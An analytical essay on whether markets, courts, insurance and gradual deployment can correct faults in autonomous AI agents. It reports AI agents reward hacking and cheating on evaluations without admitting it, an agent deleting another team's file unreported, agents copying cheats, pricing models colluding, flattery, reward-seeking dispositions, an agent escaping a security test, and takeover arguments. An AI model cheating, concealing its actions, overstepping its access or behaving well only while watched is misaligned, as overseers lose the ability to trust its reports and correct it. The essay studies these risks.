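*AI as Normal Technology* (2025), published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, makes the most detailed recent argument for fixing problems as they arise. The Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, who wrote it, aren't accelerationists. They predict that AI will take decades to transform the economy, because firms have to build products around each new method and then change how they work. Factory owners got little extra productivity from electricity for nearly 40 years after Edison's first central generating station, until they redesigned whole factories around it. Adoption is even slower where mistakes have serious consequences. A sepsis prediction tool from the health software company Epic looked accurate in internal tests but missed two-thirds of cases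 in hospitals. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics.

Slow adoption gives buyers time to become wary and regulators time to act. Automated trading probably contributed to the Flash Crash of 2010, a sudden fall in share prices, and regulators then introduced new curbs such as circuit breakers, which halt trading when prices move too fast. Narayanan and Kapoor expect both benefits and risks to come mainly from deployment, so they think their argument holds however quickly laboratories improve their models. *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, a companion piece from September 2025, warns that readers who accepted the thesis because GPT-5 disappointed them may have misunderstood it.

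*AI is not normal technology*, a reply on LessWrong, objects that effects that start gradually may not stay gradual. Some of Narayanan and Kapoor's evidence is also dated. They cite a finding that 40% of American adults used generative AI in August 2024, but for only 0.5% to 3.5% of working hours. Two years later, nearly half of the scientists in Codreanu and colleagues' survey used AI every day.

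The delays Narayanan and Kapoor describe arise inside organisations, which must retrain staff and rewrite procedures. A self-funding agent like the Automaton needs a server and a paying customer, but no organisation has to adopt it. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention* (2026), Narayanan and Kapoor concede a similar point about criminals, who can do harm with AI without waiting for any organisation to adopt it.

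Kapoor and Narayanan recommend resilience, the capacity to withstand harm and recover from it. When worms began to spread across the early internet, software makers improved browsers and operating systems and paid people to report flaws, and defenders used the same automated bug-finders as attackers. Governments didn't restrict access to computers. Kapoor and Narayanan want similar work now for hospitals, schools and power grids, along with better screening of orders for synthetic DNA. They prefer this to restricting the release of models, because they think other developers would catch up within a few months. But markets alone wouldn't provide the resilience they recommend, since much of the work needs public money and competent officials, and they admit that the American government has so far done little.

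### Five steps to a repair

A market corrects a fault only if five steps succeed: somebody notices the harm, somebody traces it to the system that caused it, the harm falls on someone who can punish the seller, the seller responds by changing the system, and the change reaches every running copy. If each step succeeds 90% of the time, the market corrects 59% of faults. A single weak step can prevent most corrections. If four steps succeed 95% of the time but one succeeds only 20% of the time, the market corrects 16% of faults, and perfecting the other four steps would raise that only to 20%.

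A person who approves each action sees mistakes as they happen, but someone using an autonomous agent may see only the finished work, which can look right when it isn't. Researchers call it reward hacking when a system satisfies the checks on a task while violating its purpose. The UK's AI Security Institute found such behaviour in every one of its capability evaluations (*Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*). When the institute tested five frontier models on cybersecurity tasks, all five cheated and most wouldn't admit it when asked (Constantin, 2026, *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated*). People or other models usually inspect the work to detect reward hacking, but Efroni (2026) warns in *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* that neither is reliable. Efroni instead plants known loopholes in test tasks so that a program can detect whether an agent used one,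 which customers can't do with real work.

Users notice many problems with agents after release. Reward Hacking in the Wild's *Your AIs don't do what you want. This is really bad* collects 3,607 public complaints about agents, mostly from sites that programmers use. A language model sorted the complaints, and nobody verified the events. The model rated 79% of the incidents negligible or minor and 3.4% severe. Overeagerness, which is easy to spot, appears in 43% of the complaints, while only 15 complaints concern hidden backdoors. Complaints alone can't show whether agents rarely create backdoors or users rarely find them.

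Accountability requires tracing harm to a person or a firm. That is easy when a customer buys answers from one company, but an agent may involve the developer of the model, the programmer who wrote the software around it, the person who gave it instructions and the firm that rents out the server, and each can blame the others. If the agent pays in stablecoins, an investigator can follow its payments from wallet to wallet on the public blockchain, but the wallets may not have names attached. Mathias Biilmann, who runs the web company Netlify, complains in *Natural pacing through human accountability* (Biilmann, 2026) that after OpenAI's agents attacked other companies' systems, most accounts described what the agents had done rather than what OpenAI had done.

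Even a correct trace achieves little if the victim cannot put pressure on the seller. A stranger who receives unwanted advertising from the agent, for example, cannot stop paying it as a dissatisfied customer could. If the agent funds itself, there is also no owner paying its bills who might ask what the money was for. An agent with a bad reputation can also start again with a new domain and a new wallet.

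Bankruptcy removes harmful agents only when the harm also hurts their business. An ordinary company that loses customers tells its engineers to find out why. An agent that can edit its own code may respond faster, but it will look for any change that restores its income. A better service would do that, but a more persuasive sales pitch might too. If the agent finds nothing that works, it runs out of money and stops.

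A company can easily reach every copy of a model that it runs on its own servers, but this is hard when agents have funded child agents. Stopping the original agent may not stop the behaviour if other agents have picked it up. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 preregistered experiments, with 20,111 agents, on what happens when agents can see one another's work. Agents that rarely cheated alone mostly cheated after seeing a teammate do it. When the shared record showed that the cheat had been accepted, 94% copied it, and 34% still cheated when an AI reviewer had rejected it. On a new problem with an empty record, 70% of agents that had earlier seen an accepted cheat cheated again, compared with 32% of those that had seen none. In networks of 256 agents, 44% of those with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the rest.

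Vaid used tasks with automatic checks, which encourage this kind of cheating, so the rates for ordinary commercial work may be lower. But the experiments suggest that an operator who catches one agent cheating should delete the trick from the shared record, because other agents can still see how it works if it is only marked as rejected.

### An agent worth running and worth banning

Suppose an agent is worth $100 to its user but does $150 of harm to outsiders, for example by flooding a public service with automated requests. Economists call such harm an externality. If the victims recover a fifth of their losses through the courts, the user pays them $30 and still gains $70, so she keeps running the agent. The payment only transfers money from the user to the victims, so society as a whole is still $50 worse off.

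The user would stop once victims recovered more than two-thirds of the harm. But she may have a better choice than stopping. Suppose a safeguard that costs 40 would prevent all the harm:

| Share of harm that victims recover | User's gain without the safeguard | User's gain with it | What she does | Society's gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 70 | 60 | Runs it without | −50 |
| 30% | 55 | 60 | Buys the safeguard | 60 |
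| 70% | −5 | 60 | Buys the safeguard | 60 |
| 100% | −50 | 60 | Buys the safeguard | 60 |

She buys the safeguard once victims can recover more than about 27%. Liability can therefore be far from perfect if cheap safeguards exist, but it has to be much stronger if the only remedy is to switch the agent off.

Competition makes it harder for markets to correct harm to people who aren't a firm's customers. A firm that adds a safeguard against such harm has higher costs than a rival that doesn't, and its customers have no reason to pay the difference because they suffer none of the harm. In Hayek's example, a higher tin price leads people to use less tin because they have to pay for what they use. Nobody has to pay for the time that strangers lose to an agent's spam, so no price rises to discourage it.

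O'Neill, Vrizzi and colleagues (2026), in *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence*, criticize effective accelerationism for what they call "blind faith in markets" to guide technology. They would replace the pursuit of economic growth altogether, which goes much further than charging for harm. The example doesn't support that, because an agent could do 150 of harm in an economy with no growth, and making its user pay would solve the problem there too.

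Biilmann thinks accountability will slow AI down naturally, since no company can survive if it keeps causing accidents. He contrasts Waymo, which expanded its driverless taxi service only as fast as it could operate safely, with Cruise, which launched too early and collapsed. In October 2023, another car struck a pedestrian in San Francisco and threw her into the path of a Cruise taxi, which dragged her about 20 feet. California's motor vehicle department then suspended the driverless permits Cruise needed to operate, so a regulator stopped the company before passengers had much chance to go elsewhere. The department could act because the victim was visible and everybody knew whose car it was. A regulator could not do the same to an agent that anyone may launch without a permit, from a machine rented without an account.

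### When customers like the fault

Sometimes the customers best placed to punish a seller for a flaw enjoy the flaw. One example is the GPT-4o update that OpenAI withdrew in April 2025 because it flattered users. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains how this happened. When OpenAI trains a model, software scores the model's answers and adjusts it to give more answers like those that score well. For this update, OpenAI added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to the score, and people tend to approve of answers that agree with them. OpenAI believes that this and several other changes, each of which had looked beneficial alone, together weakened the main signal that had kept flattery in check.

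The new model not only complimented people but also validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. This behaviour came partly from training on the same kind of approval that later misled OpenAI in its small trial.

The later steps of the correction went well. The rollout finished on Friday 25 April, and by Sunday OpenAI could see that something was wrong. That night it changed the standing instructions that the model receives before each conversation. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. Everyone knew OpenAI was responsible, and it controlled every copy of the model. If the same fault had been in published weights, or in thousands of separate agents that earned more when customers felt good about themselves, nobody could have withdrawn it in a day.

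An accelerationist can fairly count the April repair of GPT-4o as a success, because public complaints brought it about within a week. But the complaints had to outweigh good ratings, which gave the company a commercial reason to leave the model unchanged. When OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5 that August, so many users missed the older model's warmth that the company restored it for paying customers within days. These users wanted the repaired version, but the warmth they missed was the same quality that had gone too far in April.

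OpenAI said it would in future block a launch over behaviour problems even when trial results looked good, in effect promising to give its customers' ratings less weight than its own judgement.

### Pricing software that learned not to compete

Algorithmic pricing can also weaken the competition that is supposed to correct autonomous systems. In "Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion" (2020), Emilio Calvano and three colleagues had simple learning programs set prices in a simulated market. In each round, two sellers each chose one of 15 prices, knowing only the prices from the previous round. Each program began by trying prices at random and gradually came to favour those that had earned the most. The researchers did not tell the programs to cooperate, and the programs could not exchange messages.

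The programs nevertheless learned to keep prices high. On a scale from 0% for the profit under full competition to 100% for a monopolist's profit, their profits typically reached 70% to 90%, and 85% in the main example. The figure fell to 64% with three sellers and 56% with four. When the researchers forced one program to cut its price, the other cut too, and then both gradually raised their prices again over the following rounds. These short price wars made cutting unprofitable, and human cartels hold together in much the same way.

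Learning this took hundreds of thousands of rounds, so some economists doubted that it would happen in real markets. Stephanie Assad, Robert Clark, Daniel Ershov and Lei Xu looked for it among German petrol stations, which must report every price change to the authorities. They couldn't see which stations had bought pricing software, so they inferred it from sudden changes in how often and how quickly a station adjusted its prices. In their 2020 working paper, stations with local competitors raised their margins by an average of 9% after adopting the software, while stations without competitors showed no rise. Where two stations shared a local market, margins rose by 28% if both adopted and not at all if only one did. The increase began about a year after adoption, which suggests that the programs needed time to learn. The study's main weakness is that it had to infer which stations used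 the software. Better software alone doesn't easily explain the results, because it should also have helped stations without competitors.

Language models don't need the long training that Calvano's algorithms did. In "Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models" (2024), Sara Fish, Yannai Gonczarowski and Ran Shorrer put GPT-4 in a similar market, with plain-English instructions to seek long-run profit and no mention of collusion. Within 300 rounds, pairs of agents settled on prices well above the competitive level. Small changes in the instructions affected how far prices rose above that level, and the models' written plans often included avoiding a price war.

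In all of these markets, each program did what its owner wanted. Aligning every agent with its user would not have helped the customers, who felt the harm but had no cheaper seller to turn to. They would struggle in court too, since cartel law in most countries requires some form of agreement between firms. New competitors can break the pattern where entry is easy, as it often is online, and the profit gains Calvano reports shrink as sellers are added. Entry is harder in other markets, such as petrol sales on a village road with only one station.

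### A league table for cheating

If buyers can't see faults, one remedy is to publish them. On 1 December 2026 the security start-up Gray Swan launched the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of its own safety tests. One of its 17 benchmarks measures how often agents cheat to complete ordinary tasks. For each of 20 models, it averages the share of runs with cheating over 25 scenarios. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes one scenario in which an agent had to free up space in a shared store. The agent deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using, then finished without reporting it. The person who gave the order would have got the space and might never have learned that the file was deleted.

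| Model | Developer | Share of runs with cheating |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | OpenAI | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google DeepMind | 8.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | Anthropic | 14.1% |
| Grok 4.7 | xAI | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google DeepMind | 62.8% |

Small gaps in this table mean little. Faisal gives Claude Opus 5.5 a range of 1.2% to 7.8%, so its rank relative to some neighbours is uncertain, but no plausible error would put Gemini 3.8 Flash near the top. Gray Swan also sells private tests to AI developers, though it pays for the public ones itself under a written conflict-of-interest policy. It keeps the test items secret so that they don't end up in training data.

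Results like these also depend on how a task is worded. Hoang (2026), in *Reward-Hacking is potentially ill-defined*, asked an Astra model to show its own ability at chess in an environment that contained a strong chess program. The model used the program in all 20 games and never disclosed this. When Hoang defined "own ability" as the model's own reasoning, the model didn't use the program in any of five games. That is a tiny sample, but a buyer whose instructions are vaguer than Gray Swan's could get much more cheating than the table shows.

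The tracker makes faults easier to notice and gives developers something to compete on. They seem to have had some reason to improve already, since Anthropic's rate fell from 14.1% with Opus 5 to 4.1% with Opus 5.5 before anyone published a table. It's too early to know whether the tracker will lead buyers to switch. They will probably care most about cheating that costs them money. In the externality example, a user who pays for only a fifth of the harm would pay at most 30 extra for an agent that did none, although such an agent would spare other people 150.

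### If AI does both the work and the buying

*Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), by Jan Kulveit, Raymond Douglas and colleagues, argues that markets serve human wishes largely because firms need humans as workers, who can resign or strike, and as customers, who can go elsewhere. If AI replaces the workers, wages make up less of total income, people buy a smaller share of what firms sell, and firms have less reason to please them. A firm that keeps its human staff out of principle loses to one that doesn't. Those who gain can also use their wealth to lobby for rules that suit them. All of this can happen without an AI rebelling or an owner intending it.

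People could get richer even as their share of spending fell. Suppose they account for 70 of every 100 units of spending, and AI-run businesses buying for their own purposes account for 30. If human spending grows by 2% a year and AI-run businesses' spending by 15%, people spend about 49% more after 20 years, but their share of the total falls from 70% to 17%. Kulveit and colleagues worry that people will then have to bid against far richer buyers for land and energy, and will no longer have the influence to change the rules.

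The example assumes that AI-run businesses buy things for their own ends, but most business spending ultimately serves consumers. A bakery buys flour because somebody will eat the bread. If people own the AI-run firms, the profits go to people, who spend them on what they want. Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at Redwood Research, made a related objection in the LessWrong discussion of the paper. He doubted that the outcome was plausible if developers can cheaply align each AI with the person it works for, since people could then have AI systems look after their interests.

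Narayanan and Kapoor also expect people to keep working. Once a machine can do a task, the price of that task tends to fall, and people move to tasks that machines can't yet do. Narayanan and Kapoor think controlling AI will make up a growing part of many jobs.

These are good replies about the next decade or so. Greenblatt's works best for people who own something, because someone with no savings has little for an AI to manage once her labour isn't worth much. The argument from ownership also fails if an agent like the Automaton spends its income on servers and copies of itself. An agent that pays its owner a dividend will grow more slowly than an equally good one that reinvests everything, so selection favours the agents that return least to people. Such agents are a negligible part of the economy today. Governments could keep it that way by requiring every agent to have an owner who receives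 its profits and answers for its debts.

### Making somebody pay

The most direct way to correct the externality is to raise the share of their losses that victims recover. Under ordinary negligence law, a victim has to show that the defendant was careless, which is hard when there is no settled standard for careful use of an autonomous agent. Strict liability makes the defendant pay whether or not he was careless, but the victim still has to prove who caused the harm, and strict liability doesn't make that easier to trace.

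The European Union is moving partly in this direction. Its revised Product Liability Directive, adopted in 2024, extends strict liability for defective products to software, including AI, that companies put on the market after 9 December 2026. It covers injury, damage to property and the loss of personal data. It does not cover purely financial losses, such as paying too much for petrol.

Liability is also limited to what the defendant can pay, which the economist Steven Shavell called the judgment-proof problem in 1986. Suppose the agent's 150 of expected harm comes from a one-in-a-thousand chance of causing 150,000, and its operator owns only 10,000. Even perfect courts can then take no more than 10,000, so the expected cost of being sued is 10. Running the agent is still worth 90 to the operator, who would lose money by paying 40 for a safeguard. A self-funding agent with an anonymous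 creator is an extreme case, because the victim may be able to recover only what is in the agent's wallet, which could be as little as a week's server rent.

Compulsory insurance can help here, as it does with drivers. If the law requires cover of 50,000, a fair premium is 50. The agent would still be worth running at that price, but spending 40 on the safeguard would now save the 50 premium, provided the safeguard removes the risk and the insurer can check that it's there. Insuring a third of the possible harm is therefore enough to change the decision. A government could require firms that rent out servers to ask self-funding agents for proof of cover first, although some agents would then move to servers abroad.

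Insurers have to be willing to cover autonomous agents. They price car insurance from long records of accidents that mostly happen independently of one another. Agents have short records, which go out of date with each new model, and ten thousand agents running on one model may all fail at once. Verisk, which writes standard policy forms for American insurers, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI in January 2026. Published test results, such as how often an agent cheats, could make pricing easier. Unlike the agent's user, an insurer would care about cheating even when it harmed only outsiders.

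No insurer could pay for a catastrophe that killed most of its customers, and no court would be there to award damages. The law professor Gabriel Weil proposed in 2024 that courts should charge for such risks in advance, by adding punitive damages when a smaller accident shows that a developer risked a much worse one. Suppose a system has a one-in-a-million chance each year of doing $1 trillion of harm, which is an expected loss of $1 million a year. If the same weakness causes a minor accident about once in a hundred years of operation, each accident should carry an extra $100 million in damages. A large company could pay that, and would spend a lot to avoid it. If the chance of catastrophe is one in a thousand, the extra charge becomes $100 billion, which would bankrupt almost any developer, so the threat of a larger award would not deter it further.

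Weil's scheme works only if a minor accident happens before a catastrophe. Biilmann expects accidents all along the way from today's AI to anything that could threaten humanity, and he is probably right about most faults. But a system that behaved well while people could still stop it would cause no early accidents for courts and insurers to charge for.

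## Can an early mistake be undone later?

Courts, insurers and customers can correct a system only while people are still able to change or stop it. Norbert Wiener, the mathematician who founded cybernetics, explained how people could lose that ability in *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* (1960). He described programs that could beat their own programmers at draughts after 10 to 20 hours of training. He allowed that people might eventually understand any machine they build, but warned that the machine may finish its task long before they understand it, so their criticism would come too late to be useful.

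An off switch isn't enough by itself, because someone has to know when to press it. Wiener compared the operator to a patient with locomotor ataxia, whose muscles work but who can't stand because he can't sense his body's position. In another of his examples, an owner programs a bottle factory for maximum productivity and goes bankrupt, surrounded by unsaleable bottles, before learning that he should have stopped six months earlier. The owner has time to act but gets the information too late. Buterin calls this problem feedback distance.

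Wiener concluded that if people can't interfere with a machine once it has started, they must make sure beforehand that its aim is the one they actually want, and not "merely a colorful imitation of it". This applies only to machines that people can't interrupt in time, so it doesn't require perfecting the aim of a travel-booking agent that asks before it pays. Developers can meet Wiener's demand by getting the aim right or by keeping the machine slow and visible enough for people to stop it. He also called it naive to assume that the faster people rush to use new powers, the better.

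Wiener's most extreme case was a learning machine that decides when to launch nuclear weapons. It would have to learn from war games, because enough real wars to train it would probably wipe out humanity. If the games' rules for winning differ from what the country actually wants, the machine may follow a strategy that wins under those rules but destroys the country.

### Only one attempt

Yudkowsky and Soares make a similar argument about any AI that could overpower humanity. In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, they distinguish the time before such a system exists, when developers can make mistakes, study them and train the model again, from the time after, when a system with the wrong aims could prevent anyone from trying again. Developers therefore have to work out their methods on systems that can't overpower people and then rely on those methods for one that can. Yudkowsky and Soares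 compare this with launching a space probe, which engineers can test on the ground but can't bring back for repairs.

They also think the first powerful system would probably have the wrong aims. Developers train a model until it behaves well rather than writing its aims directly, and many different aims could produce the same good behaviour. A capable system with the wrong aims would have a reason to behave well while people could still stop it, so they could learn little from its record about what it would do afterwards.

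Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher who helped develop training on human feedback, answered an earlier version of this argument in 2022. He agreed that developers must get alignment right on the first critical attempt, but said they can learn from failures before it. He argued that if capabilities rise gradually, weaker systems will deceive people or break rules, get caught, and give researchers something to study. *Whoever Defines the Reward Defines the Intelligence* (Brinsa, 2026) recounts a failure of this kind from July 2026, when an OpenAI agent left a security test and compromised another company's systems.

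How much these warnings help depends on how many faults they miss. Suppose a training method has ten independent faults, any of which would be fatal in a system that can overpower people. If weaker systems reveal each fault 90% of the time, developers find all ten only 35% of the time. To have a 90% chance of finding them all, they need to find each one 99% of the time. But if a missed fault is fatal only a tenth of the time, humanity has a 90% chance of survival even at the 90% detection rate. So Christiano's reply works only if the warnings are very good or people can survive getting the first powerful system slightly wrong.

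Gradual progress could make an early mistake easier to undo. If several developers have systems of similar strength, one faulty system might not be able to overpower everyone else. This is less reassuring if the developers all train their systems the same way, because the systems may then share faults. Gradual progress also can't reveal a fault that appears only once a system has a real chance of overpowering everyone else. In *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* (evhub, 2025), Anthropic researcher Evan Hubinger writes that he thinks most current language models are pretty well aligned, but he remains very worried about later ones.

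### How a small lead becomes permanent

A mistake can also last even if no AI overpowers anyone. Economists call a process path dependent when early events strongly shape its later outcome, even after the causes of those events are gone. In 1989 Brian Arthur traced path dependence to increasing returns, which arise when a product becomes more useful as more people adopt it.

In Arthur's model, customers arrive one at a time and choose between two products. Half prefer one and half the other. Suppose customers value getting the product they prefer as much as 30 extra users. While neither product leads by more than 30 users, everyone buys the one they prefer. Once one product has a larger lead, every later customer buys it, even those who would have preferred its rival. If customers arrive in random order, one product is certain to gain such a lead eventually, on average after fewer than a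 thousand customers. The rival can lose this way even if it would have been much better with a million users.

A simpler model uses an urn with 7 red balls and 3 blue ones. Someone draws a ball at random, returns it with another of the same colour, and repeats this thousands of times. The share of red balls settles at a different level in each run of the experiment. These levels average 70%, with a standard deviation of about 14 percentage points, and red ends up in the minority in about 9% of runs. Starting with 70 red balls out of 100 gives the same average, but the standard deviation is under 5 points and red almost never ends up in the minority. The first few draws matter most because each new ball is then a large part of the total.

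The same is true of a deliberate correction. Suppose red represents a fault, and someone adds blue balls to reduce it:

| Balls in the urn, 70% of them red | Expected long-run share of red after adding 10 blue balls | Blue balls needed to halve the share of red |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 35% | 10 |
| 100 | 64% | 100 |
| 1,000 | 69% | 1,000 |

In the urn model, a mistake can always be corrected, but the effort required grows in proportion to the number of balls already in the urn. As in Collingridge's dilemma, people usually recognise the mistake only when the urn is already quite full.

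The economists Stan Liebowitz and Stephen Margolis think harmful lock-in is much rarer than such models suggest. The standard example was the QWERTY keyboard, which supposedly survived although typists would be faster on the Dvorak layout. In 1990 they showed that the evidence for Dvorak was weak. August Dvorak himself was probably involved in the wartime US Navy study that produced some of the best-known results, and a more careful government test in the 1950s found no advantage in retraining typists. They also argued that if a better product is worth more than the cost of switching, someone can make money by helping people switch, for instance by lending out the new product at first or making it compatible with the old one.

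In a 1995 paper, they separated choices that people regret only in hindsight from choices that people could have known to avoid at the time, and counted only the second kind as market failures. That is reasonable if the question is whom to blame for a poor keyboard layout. But with AI, a mistake that nobody could have foreseen may be just as harmful, and the possibility of one is a reason to keep the choice open. Their remedy also depends on customers being free to leave and on the people harmed being among those customers.

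### Copies that spread

Suppose a faulty agent earns enough to copy itself once a month, and every copy does the same. If people notice the fault after three months, they have to find 8 agents, but after a year they have to find 4,096. With a 99% chance of stopping each one, they have a 92% chance of stopping all 8, but they should expect to miss about 41 of the 4,096. Those 41 would grow back to 4,096 in under seven months. The example assumes that servers and paying customers don't run out, though eventually they would.

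Ordinary software gives some idea of how well later fixes work. In October 2008, Microsoft released a patch for the flaw that the Conficker worm began exploiting a month later, yet the worm was still on hundreds of thousands of computers after a decade. This supports both sides, because the patch didn't reach every machine but reached enough of them to make Conficker a nuisance instead of a disaster. However, a self-funding agent might pay for new machines and rewrite itself to get around a patch, which Conficker couldn't do.

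Competition among copies might remove bad behaviour without anyone having to find it. *Adapting the Process of Adaptation* (Lo and Zhao, 2026) models how fast this would happen. In each generation, one of two actions succeeds. Copies that chose it multiply, and the rest leave no successors. If the first action succeeds 80% of the time, the fastest-growing family of agents is one in which 80% of the copies choose that action, because a family whose copies always chose the same action would eventually die out.

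If another family splits evenly between the two actions, the better family typically grows by about 21% relative to it in each generation. If the better family starts as one agent in a hundred, it reaches the other's size after about 24 generations, and if it starts as one in a million, after about 72. Those 72 generations take ten weeks if copies replace one another daily, but 24 years if each generation is a new model released every four months.

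Lo and Zhao then let the agents generate variants of themselves and keep whichever scores best. This speeds up adaptation, but toward the wrong target if the score is wrong. An evaluator that assigned every action a 50% success rate would turn a good family into the evenly split one, and testing more variants would make this happen sooner. The family's measured performance would improve throughout. Selection by real results could still correct the error eventually, but perhaps slowly.

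Selection also favours whatever keeps copies running, which may differ from what people want. *Alignment by Socialization* (2026) applies the same kind of model to deployed assistants that must choose whether to complete a task, such as sending a document, or refuse. Users decide which choice to reward, and unrewarded copies disappear. If users usually reward a completed task even when the assistant should have refused, selection will preserve the mistake.

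### Institutions that can't let go

From 1999 the British Post Office ran its branches on Horizon, accounting software supplied by Fujitsu. Faults in Horizon sometimes made it look as if money was missing. The Post Office blamed the people who ran the branches, and courts convicted more than 900 of them between 1999 and 2015, mostly in cases the Post Office brought itself. English courts presumed that a computer was working properly unless someone gave them reason to doubt it. In 2019 the High Court found that Horizon's faults could cause such shortfalls. Parliament overturned hundreds of convictions in 2024, but the Post Office was still using the software in 2025.

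The Post Office's Horizon software wasn't autonomous and didn't resist correction. Engineers could have fixed individual faults within weeks, but the Post Office had come to depend on the claim that the software was reliable, and admitting otherwise would have cast doubt on its prosecutions. Liebowitz and Margolis's remedy of switching to a different system couldn't work here, because the people harmed by the faults had no choice of system.

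The millennium bug is a more encouraging case. To save memory, programmers had stored years as two digits since the 1960s, so many computers would have read 2000 as 1900. Organisations all over the world depended on this software, yet they repaired most of what mattered in time, for about $300 billion by a widely quoted estimate. They knew when their systems would fail and expected to suffer from it themselves. Few faults in AI systems have a known date, and an organisation that has dismissed the staff who used to do the work can't easily switch the AI off to look for a fault.

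### Dispositions that training leaves behind

A mistake can also persist inside a model. In reinforcement learning, a grader (usually an automated program) scores a model's attempts at many tasks, much as OpenAI's software scored GPT-4o's answers. Developers hope the model will learn to do the tasks, but it may instead learn to work out what the grader rewards, a disposition researchers call reward-seeking.

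The two are hard to tell apart because they produce the same behaviour whenever the grader rewards the right thing. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, separated them by changing what models believed. They took versions of OpenAI's o3 from different stages of a training run that included no safety training, and trained two copies of each on different sets of invented documents. One set said that the grader rewarded finishing the task while OpenAI's leadership valued honesty, and the other said the reverse. They used training rather than instructions because a capable model might disbelieve claims in its instructions or recognise a test.

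Each copy then faced a task it could complete only by breaking an explicit promise to be honest. A copy from late in training broke the promise 87% of the time if it had learned that the grader rewarded completion, and 9% of the time if it had learned that the grader rewarded honesty. For a copy from earlier in training, the figures were 40% and 24%. More training had made the model's honesty depend much more on what it had learned the grader rewarded. Across 14 coding tests, later versions also favored the grader over users and developers more than earlier versions did.

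The result may not hold for every model. In *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, vigji (2026) repeated the experiment on Olmo 3 and did not find the effect. Olmo 3 is an open model whose developers publish versions from before and after reinforcement learning. Its training differs from o3's in many ways, and neither experiment shows which difference matters.

The late model was very honest when it expected honesty to be rewarded, so the 9% could be read as good news. But Højmark and colleagues explain why rewarding honesty may not remove the underlying disposition. A reward-seeker that correctly predicts what the grader will reward scores as well as an honest model, so training has nothing to penalise. The reward-seeker may learn only when honesty is rewarded, and keep behaving badly where no grader is watching.

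Geodesic's *Toy models of initialisation effects on RL dynamics* helps explain why such a disposition could become entrenched. Suppose a model initially uses one successful strategy in 6% of attempts and another in 4%, and fails in the rest. Both strategies earn the same reward, but training strengthens the first more because the model tries it more often. By Geodesic's equations, once the model succeeds 99% of the time, it uses the first strategy in about 92% of attempts and the second in under 8%. A small lead in the urn stays small on average, but here it grows until the first strategy is used almost exclusively, even though it is no better. If the first strategy is reward-seeking and the second is honest effort, the grader's scores won't show which one has become dominant.

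The outcome changes when one behaviour earns more reward than the other. In another of Geodesic's examples, honest effort succeeds at 80% of the tasks and cheating always earns full marks. A model that rarely cheats at first learns to work honestly, but with enough further training it switches to cheating. In this example, a good early disposition gives no lasting protection against a bad reward. By the same reasoning, a reward that clearly favours good behaviour overrides a bad disposition, so early habits matter most when the reward doesn't distinguish between them. Geodesic stresses that these are toy models and don't prove that large language models behave this way.

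Random variation during training can have a similar effect. Zhong (2026), in *Self-reward can elicit diverse model personas*, trained a small model 60 times from the same starting point, on the same prompts in the same order, with the model setting its own rewards. The 60 versions developed somewhat different personalities, and some produced claims of having feelings while others produced gibberish. This is an extreme case, because self-reward removes most of the outside pressure that would normally make the runs similar.

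The variety of the training tasks may also matter. Suppose a model makes 1,000 attempts, split evenly among its tasks. With 10 tasks, it has 100 attempts to learn a method specific to each one, but with 1,000 tasks, it has only one attempt at each. Either way, it can practice working out what the grader rewards on all 1,000 attempts, as long as that habit carries over between tasks. *Physics of RL*, an earlier toy model, led to the hypothesis that more varied training makes reward-seeking more likely, provided that reward-seeking also earns somewhat higher scores on average.

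Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), which Teun van der Weij wrote with colleagues there and at OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, gives such arguments stronger support. It presents a method for measuring which training pressures make a trait more common, and tests the method on real training runs. It also predicts that, for a fixed amount of computing power, more varied training favours strategies that work everywhere, such as reward-seeking. If so, developers who broaden training to make models more capable may be unintentionally making reward-seeking more common.

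Good behaviour that has become rare can be hard to restore through training. In *RL Can Only Reinforce What It Sees Succeed*, Sanchez-Corcuera, Zulaika and colleagues (2026) trained small models on a puzzle and found that when the right action was rare, each run learned it everywhere or not at all. A run had an even chance of learning the action when it was expected to succeed in about 35 groups of attempts. If a model tries the right action once in 10,000 attempts and training uses groups of 16, an even chance requires about 22,000 groups. Developers can reduce that number by first training the model on examples of the right action, if they know what it is.

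### Misbehaviour that developers have reduced

Other results suggest that developers can often train bad behaviour away. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), on the training of a model called Beam, gives an equation for how fast a behaviour spreads or shrinks. The log-odds of the behaviour (the logarithm of the ratio between attempts that show it and attempts that don't) change at a rate proportional to

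g × π × (1 − π),

where π is the share of attempts that show the behaviour and g is its advantage in reward. Changing the reward makes g negative, and the equation accurately predicted how far this suppressed misbehaviour. A related equation predicted the gains in reward across 318 training runs fairly well.

The same equation implies that repair takes much less training early on. If g stays fixed, reducing a behaviour from 99% of attempts to half takes about eight times as much training as reducing it from 90%. Progress also slows when the behaviour is rare. At 1%, the log-odds change only about a twenty-fifth as fast as at 50%, so the last traces of a fault are hard to remove. Repair at any stage requires a grader that can recognise the misbehaviour.

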